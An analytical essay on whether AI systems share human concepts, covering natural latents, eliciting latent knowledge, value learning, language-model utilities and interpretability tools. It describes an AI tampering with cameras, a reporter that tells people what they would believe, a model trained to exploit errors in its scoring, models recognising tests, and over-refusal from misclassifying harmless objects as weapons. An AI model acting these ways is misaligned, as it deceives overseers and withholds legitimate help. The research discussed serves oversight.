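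Another theorem, from *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), connects concepts with probabilities inside language models. It assumes that hidden concepts generate both a text and the word that follows it. If the data are diverse enough, a model trained to predict the next word represents a text as approximately a linear transformation of the concepts' log probabilities given that text. If recovery is one of these concepts, the model already represents a bridge probability, the probability that Ana has recovered given a description of her month, though someone would still have to find it among the model's other quantities. The theorem also assumes that concepts like ours generate the text, so it doesn't show whether an AI that learned from other kinds of data would have them.

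### Whether desirabilities help with the match

These theorems give no reason to prefer desirabilities to a utility function. A utility function that assigns 10 to "recovered" and 0 to "not recovered" can use the same function from K to H, and it also gives the sleep programme a value of 6. In the approximate case, both approaches take an average weighted by probability.

The theorems suggest transferring desirabilities for propositions that are redundant over shared observations, because those propositions are certain to have a match. This would cover most of what a person cares about if they can express it in such propositions. Desirabilities for other propositions may still transfer, but without a guarantee. A person's algebra contains many of these, such as "Ana felt hopeful for a moment on Tuesday", which different observations don't reveal separately.

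### Agreement about the observations

The person wanted the AI's help because it predicts Ana's month better than they can. The theorem assumes that the person and the AI make the same predictions, so it may not apply where the AI knows more.

Suppose the person believes that sleep and mood always recover together, and judges recovery by either one. For the person, recovery is then redundant over sleep and mood. The AI, however, gives a 10 percent chance that Ana's sleep will recover and her mood will not. In the AI's model the two measures sometimes give different answers, so no variable can match both. More evidence might persuade the person to accept the AI's forecast, but they would then have to decide which measure they had cared about.

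Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires the agents to agree only about the observations. The person and the AI could therefore restrict themselves to records they both predict equally well. That may be enough to match a concept in familiar circumstances, but it doesn't guarantee that the match will hold under a new treatment whose effects only the AI can foresee.

The agents must also agree on how to divide up the observations. If Ana's notes are divided by month, each part may show whether she has recovered, but if they are divided by symptom, some parts, such as her sleep record, may not. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist, and use words for those. Eisenstat's theory likewise requires both agents to organise answers to the same questions. Demski notes that Eisenstat avoided calling these questions "observable variables",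 because dividing observations into variables already imposes a way of thinking about them. The agents must therefore share some concepts before either theorem can establish that others correspond.

### Whether the things people value are natural

The best examples of natural latents come from physics. *The Plan* explains that each collision between gas molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time only the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the container help to predict anything about the gas. This is true whether a human, an alien or a superintelligence is making the prediction. No comparable argument exists to show that different agents must share the concepts of love or fairness.

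One commenter on *The Plan* doubted that such conditions exist. Concepts such as love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural for minds built like ours and unnatural for others, and how people would revise their values after long reflection may depend even more on how their minds are built. This is a serious objection to the idea that any intelligent agent would think in our terms, but a weaker one to the idea that an AI surrounded by people would have matching variables. What people find funny leaves traces in thousands of separate conversations, and an AI that predicts those conversations well must have that information, whether or not it has a sense of humour.

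The same commenter thought the theory was too simple, objecting that it groups particular objects, such as a certain tree, with kinds, such as trees in general, and that it generalizes from a few examples. Another commenter compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for the formula for a strong economy. Wentworth and Lorell call their conditions a first step. In *The Plan*, they say that natural latents show what information a high-level description must carry, but show much less about how to represent that information or what laws connect the description's variables.

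Critics in 2026 accepted the theorem but questioned how much of the world meets its conditions. They argued that even the standard summaries in physics depend on choices about which details to ignore. In their view, AI systems share our concepts because they learn from text and photographs that people made, rather than because the world has only one sensible description. Wentworth and Lorell had pointed to other evidence, such as babies learning a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already picked out most of the likely meanings. But babies are human, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of mind. The source of the match hardly matters to someone who only wants today's AI to help Ana, but it matters a good deal for future systems that learn mainly from scientific instruments or their own experiments.

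The concepts of recovery and fairness differ in how well they meet the theorem's conditions. Recovery meets them if Ana's symptoms settle into stable patterns that each month's notes reveal. Some cases would still be unclear, but there may be few of them.

Fairness is a harder case. Suppose two sisters inherit a house, and one of them is much poorer. One observer thinks a fair division is equal, and another thinks it depends on need. They can agree about every fact, including what the neighbours will say, and still disagree about whether an equal division is fair. "What the neighbours call fair" could well be a natural latent, because many separate conversations reveal it. The AI can find it if that is what the person means by "fair". But the person may mean what they would endorse after careful thought that they have not yet done. Today's observations may not determine that, and if they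 don't, neither theorem guarantees that anything in the AI's model corresponds to it.

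## Translating between human concepts and trained models

The correspondence theorems give conditions under which two agents' concepts must match. Only experiments can show whether a particular trained model contains anything that matches "Ana recovers", and they might establish any of three things. The model *represents* recovery if its internal activity contains enough information to tell whether Ana has recovered. Researchers have *located* the concept if they can read it from that activity. The model's choices *depend* on the concept if altering that activity changes what the model does in the way a change in Ana's condition should.

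A model might represent the concept of recovery in a form that nobody has found. Researchers might also detect the concept in activity that doesn't affect the model's plans. For an AI to apply the person's value of 10 to Ana's recovery, the concept has to guide the AI's choices, and people need a way to check that it does.

### Translating an answer or predicting one

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm then looks for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras to show happy people whatever was really happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since that helps it predict the footage, but people couldn't detect it by watching the footage.

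One remedy is to train a reporter, a second component that takes the model's internal state and answers questions in human terms. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what the model represents. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the visible evidence and reports that instead. If the question is whether Ana has recovered, the two might answer as follows:

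| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training case: she sleeps well, has energy and says she feels fine | Yes | Yes |
| Training case: she is exhausted and says she feels awful | No | No |
| Later case: the AI has coached her to sound cheerful, and she is still ill | No | Yes |

The human simulator has learned to translate "she has recovered" as "people believe she has recovered". More training cases of the same kind would not reveal this, because its answers differ from the direct translator's only where people are wrong. If a case like the third got into the training data, a person would mistakenly label it "yes", and the direct translator would be penalized for correctly answering "no".

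The distinction also depends on the model's state determining the answer. If Ana's energy has returned but her mood has not, there may be no answer to translate, and Demski's criterion of tracking what the person cares about would be a better guide.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict or more sensitive to the model's state. The idea is that a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the visible evidence is the same, while a direct translator's answers vary with what the model represents.

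A reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. Suppose people who hear Ana say she is better think there is a 70 percent chance that she has recovered, and this estimate is accurate. A human simulator that always answers "yes" is correct in 70 percent of cases. Another reporter could use stray digits in the model's state as a random number and answer "yes" 70 percent of the time. Its answers vary as required, but only 58 percent of them are correct (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). It would still pass its training, because it doesn't randomise when the evidence makes people certain. Preferring simple or fast reporters doesn't exclude it either, because this trick is much simpler and faster than translating whenever simulating a person is.

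The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returned to it. The paper cites two findings from 2022 as evidence that models contain knowledge that their answers don't reliably express. Kadavath and colleagues found that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and Burns and colleagues found patterns of activity related to truth without labelled examples. These findings concern what models represent and where, but neither shows that a model's choices depend on what it represents.

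*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of differing quality, each labelled with the evaluator's quality. In use, the model answers as if for an ideal evaluator. The method's success depends on how the model extrapolates from the evaluators in the training data to the ideal one. "Say what is true" fits the training data, but so does "say what a better-informed person would conclude", and the two differ in cases that would fool even the best of those evaluators.

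### Inferring values with the wrong concepts

A reporter has to translate the model's concepts into a person's. Value learning translates in the other direction, and it can fail if the learner assumes that the person sees the situation as it does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only through an unlocked building. If she thinks of every building as an obstacle, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

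The experiment replaced the city with three simple mazes. Each contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and some blue blocks. A few lighter squares in the blocks, called notches, were passable. Two of the four simulated walkers used the notches, and the other two treated every block as solid. In each pair, one walker preferred the pink goal and the other preferred the yellow. Each walker went through all three mazes.

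Rane and colleagues then compared two learning programs. One was designed on the assumption that every walker understood the notches, and it inferred only which goal the walker preferred. The other also allowed for the possibility that a walker had not noticed the notches.

The programs differed most on the walker who preferred pink but ignored the notches. This walker could reach the pink goal in one maze and had to settle for yellow in the other two. A simplified calculation shows how the programs could reach opposite conclusions. Suppose that a walker who sees a way to both goals picks the preferred one 95 percent of the time, and that a walker who sees a way to only one goal always goes there. The probability of going to pink once and yellow twice is then:

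| | Prefers pink | Prefers yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the notches | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.002 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.045 |
| Does not notice them | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

A program that uses only the first row, and starts with equal probabilities for the walker preferring yellow or pink, ends up assigning a 95 percent probability to yellow. A program that starts with equal probabilities for all four cells ends up assigning a 91 percent probability to pink. In the experiment, the first program also assigned a high probability to the wrong preference for this walker, while the second inferred the right one.

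Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker had noticed the notches. For the difficult walker, 70 percent identified the preferred goal, compared with 98 or 99 percent for each of the others. People's judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and 0.76 with the first's. Each correlation rests on only four walkers, so they are weak evidence that people reason like the second program. The 70 percent result is better evidence that most people take into account what someone else has failed to notice.

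The paper also gives an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring the person's view of the situation:

γR / (1 − γ)² × d

Here R is the largest reward available in one step, and γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The mismatch d is the furthest the person's expectations about an action's effects can be from the truth. For example, someone who thinks a step works 95 percent of the time, when it always works, has a mismatch of 0.1 for that step. With d = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit on the loss is 9, while the largest possible total reward is 10. Actual losses may be far smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a small misunderstanding does little harm.

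The second program had help that an AI would not have in Ana's case. The researchers told it that notches might matter, and the walkers' view of the maze was a simplified version of the program's own. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features and that a hand-written list of possible views would not be enough. An AI whose model contains nothing like depression would first have to construct the friend's concept, because deleting details from that model would not produce it.

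*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) later argued more broadly that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone tries to align their values. The maze experiment supports the weaker claim that the learner has to consider concepts. They do not have to come first, since the second program inferred concepts and values together from the same paths.

### Preferences that language models express

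Language models can also rank outcomes described in words, so researchers can test whether the models' preferences behave like desirabilities. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times.

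They then fitted a statistical model in which an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have averages μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), then

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

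The fit improved as models grew. For the largest models, less than 1 percent of the sampled triples were cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with the quarter expected from random choices. This is good evidence for transitivity, which is part of Jeffrey and Bolker's ordering condition.

Mazeika and colleagues came close to testing the averaging formula as well. They compared the value a model gave an uncertain outcome with the average value of its possible results. For some outcomes the odds were given, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and for others the model had to work them out. For example, the value of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was roughly the average of the values of individual candidates winning. In both cases the difference was smaller in larger models. The utility scale was derived from how consistently a model chose between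 outcomes, so its rough agreement with the models' valuations of gambles is informative.

The election example fits the form of Jeffrey's theory, because a Democratic victory is a disjunction of victories by particular candidates. But a strict test needs a separate measure of the model's probabilities, because without one, many values would pass. If one candidate's victory is worth 2 and another's is worth 6, any value from 2 to 6 for "one of them wins" is the correct weighted average under some probabilities.

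No published experiment seems to test Jeffrey and Bolker's conditions directly on language models, though such a test would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask a model to rank "Ana recovers", "Ana recovers and stays well" and "Ana recovers but relapses within a year", and check whether it places the first between the other two. They could test impartiality with the earlier comparisons of Ana's possible moves to Leeds and York.

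### Order, framing and indifference

One criticism of experiments like these is that a model's answer may depend on the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues asked the question in seven languages, altered its punctuation and spelling, rephrased it, changed the option labels and placed it among long passages of programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across these variations for both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

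The order of the options was a bigger problem. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome was listed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie. Their evidence is that the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better when answers are averaged over both orders.

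That supports averaging as a statistical method, but a model with no attitude towards two outcomes would produce the same pattern as a model that valued them equally. The difference matters because Jeffrey and Bolker require that an agent can compare any two propositions. To tell them apart, researchers could add a small improvement to one outcome, such as an extra $10. An indifferent model should then prefer the improved outcome, while a model that cannot compare the two might still answer "A".

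### From rankings to behaviour

A language model that can rank sentences about recovery or elections must represent much of what they mean. To locate the rankings, Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's internal activity. The probes grew more accurate with model size, and in larger models they predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

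The evidence that choices depend on these utilities is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest utility. It was in more than 60 percent of cases for the largest models, and in 36.6 percent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. So a ranking predicts some free choices, but the researchers did not test whether altering the activity their probes read would change the choice.

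Even if a model's choices depended entirely on its utilities, those utilities would not be the values of the person it is helping. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Models can also rank outcomes on behalf of other people. When Llama 3.3 70B played various politicians, its rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The model can therefore represent differences between people's values, but only comparing its rankings with the politicians' own answers could show whether they are accurate. To help Ana's friend, an AI would need an accurate ranking of this kind and would have to act on it instead of its own.

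### Turning internal activity into text

A probe answers only the question that researchers trained it to answer. Newer methods write out what a model's activity represents in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two extra copies of the model. The first receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's activity at one point in a text, and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to restore the numbers. Training rewards them for an accurate restoration, which the researchers score as

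1 − (average error of the restored numbers) / (average error from always guessing the mean).

A perfect restoration scores 1. The two copies first learn from summaries of the text that led to each list of numbers, after which they score about 0.3 to 0.4. By the end of training they score 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation is still lost.

This training avoids one of the reporter's difficulties because nobody has to label the correct description. If the model's activity represents Ana as still ill, a description that only predicts what her friends would conclude should restore that activity poorly. By contrast, *LatentQA* trains a decoder on activity paired with questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that such supervised methods can train only on cases where researchers can obtain the correct answer. They must then generalise to cases where nobody can, and a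 translator and a simulator may differ in those cases.

However, restoring the numbers does not guarantee a translation. The reward does not require words to have their usual meanings, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The initial summaries and a penalty on drifting too far during training keep the descriptions readable, but experiments are needed to show whether the descriptions are true.

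The clearest experiment used a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activity already mentioned a rabbit, which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activity. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This result supports all three findings, since the model represented the planned rhyme, the researchers located it, and the model's choice of words partly depended on it. The intervention worked only about half the time, perhaps because the plan was spread over several places or because the conversion back into numbers was imperfect.

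Concepts that take more judgement are harder to check. The same researchers looked for signs that a model represented its situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such signs on 26 percent of problems from a well-known programming test and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. There is no known correct answer to compare these figures with, so the researchers checked the measure by making test questions look more realistic and by adjusting the model's activity directly. The measure generally moved in the expected direction.

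Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the measure is not calibrated, so a figure of 20 percent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 percent probability to being in a test. In Ana's case, descriptions might show that the model represents one month as more like recovery than another, but they could not supply a bridge probability of 0.3 or 0.9.

The descriptions also contain errors and are more reliable about themes than about details. One description, for a text on Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A description of a model reading about Ana might therefore be right that the subject is depression but wrong about whether she has recovered, which is the detail that matters to her friend. Claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true.

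Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions could reveal a hidden motive. The researchers used a model they had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Automated auditors that had the descriptions, but not the training data, identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors without the descriptions.

By December 2026, Anthropic had moved this kind of work closer to practical use. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the company's interpretability team no longer concentrates on a complete account of how networks work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people need ways to inspect the models' internal activity. Lindsey thinks translating that activity into text is tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

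### Whether networks and people share concepts

Interpreting a single network is easier if its parts correspond to recognisable concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Cammarata in *I Can See Everything*, considers this an important result but rejects the conclusion that researchers will soon be able to interpret networks completely.

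A neuron that seems to have "one main job" may not represent the concept researchers assign to it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers had earlier found combinations of neurons that seemed to stand for single concepts. But a closer look showed that a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also produced different maps of the same network. A neuron whose main job seemed to be "recovery" might likewise respond to good medical news in general, and an AI that relied on it could mistake a cheerful letter from a doctor for Ana's recovery.

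Another approach is to look for intermediate variables, the quantities a network uses partway through a calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out concepts from a network's intermediate layers. It finds the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. These variables are better candidates for the concepts that choices depend on than patterns that merely correlate with a topic.

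There is some evidence that separate networks become more alike as they improve. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models ranked the 500 outcomes more similarly, even across models from different developers. They suggest this is because the models learned from overlapping text. If so, the agreement shows that similar data lead to similar rankings, not that any intelligent system would arrive at them. The agreement also concerns only which outcomes the models prefer, and two models could rank sentences alike while representing their contents differently.

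Language models can use a language well and still categorise things differently from people. In tests published in May 2026, models and people sorted the same set of objects into broad categories. Some models classified several vegetables as fruit, counted words as vehicles or clothing, and placed harmless objects among weapons. Such mistakes can affect a model's behaviour. For instance, a model might refuse to discuss a harmless object because it has classified it as a weapon.

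Most people have firm views about which objects are weapons, so these errors are easy to find. Testing a concept such as recovery would require cases where its usual signs disagree, such as a month of good sleep but flat mood. The theory of natural abstractions, which includes natural latents, has had few tests of this kind. *From Balls to Consciousness* criticizes researchers for testing the theory on about five examples, including an ideal gas, and calls for test cases ranging from simple objects to monogamy and consciousness.
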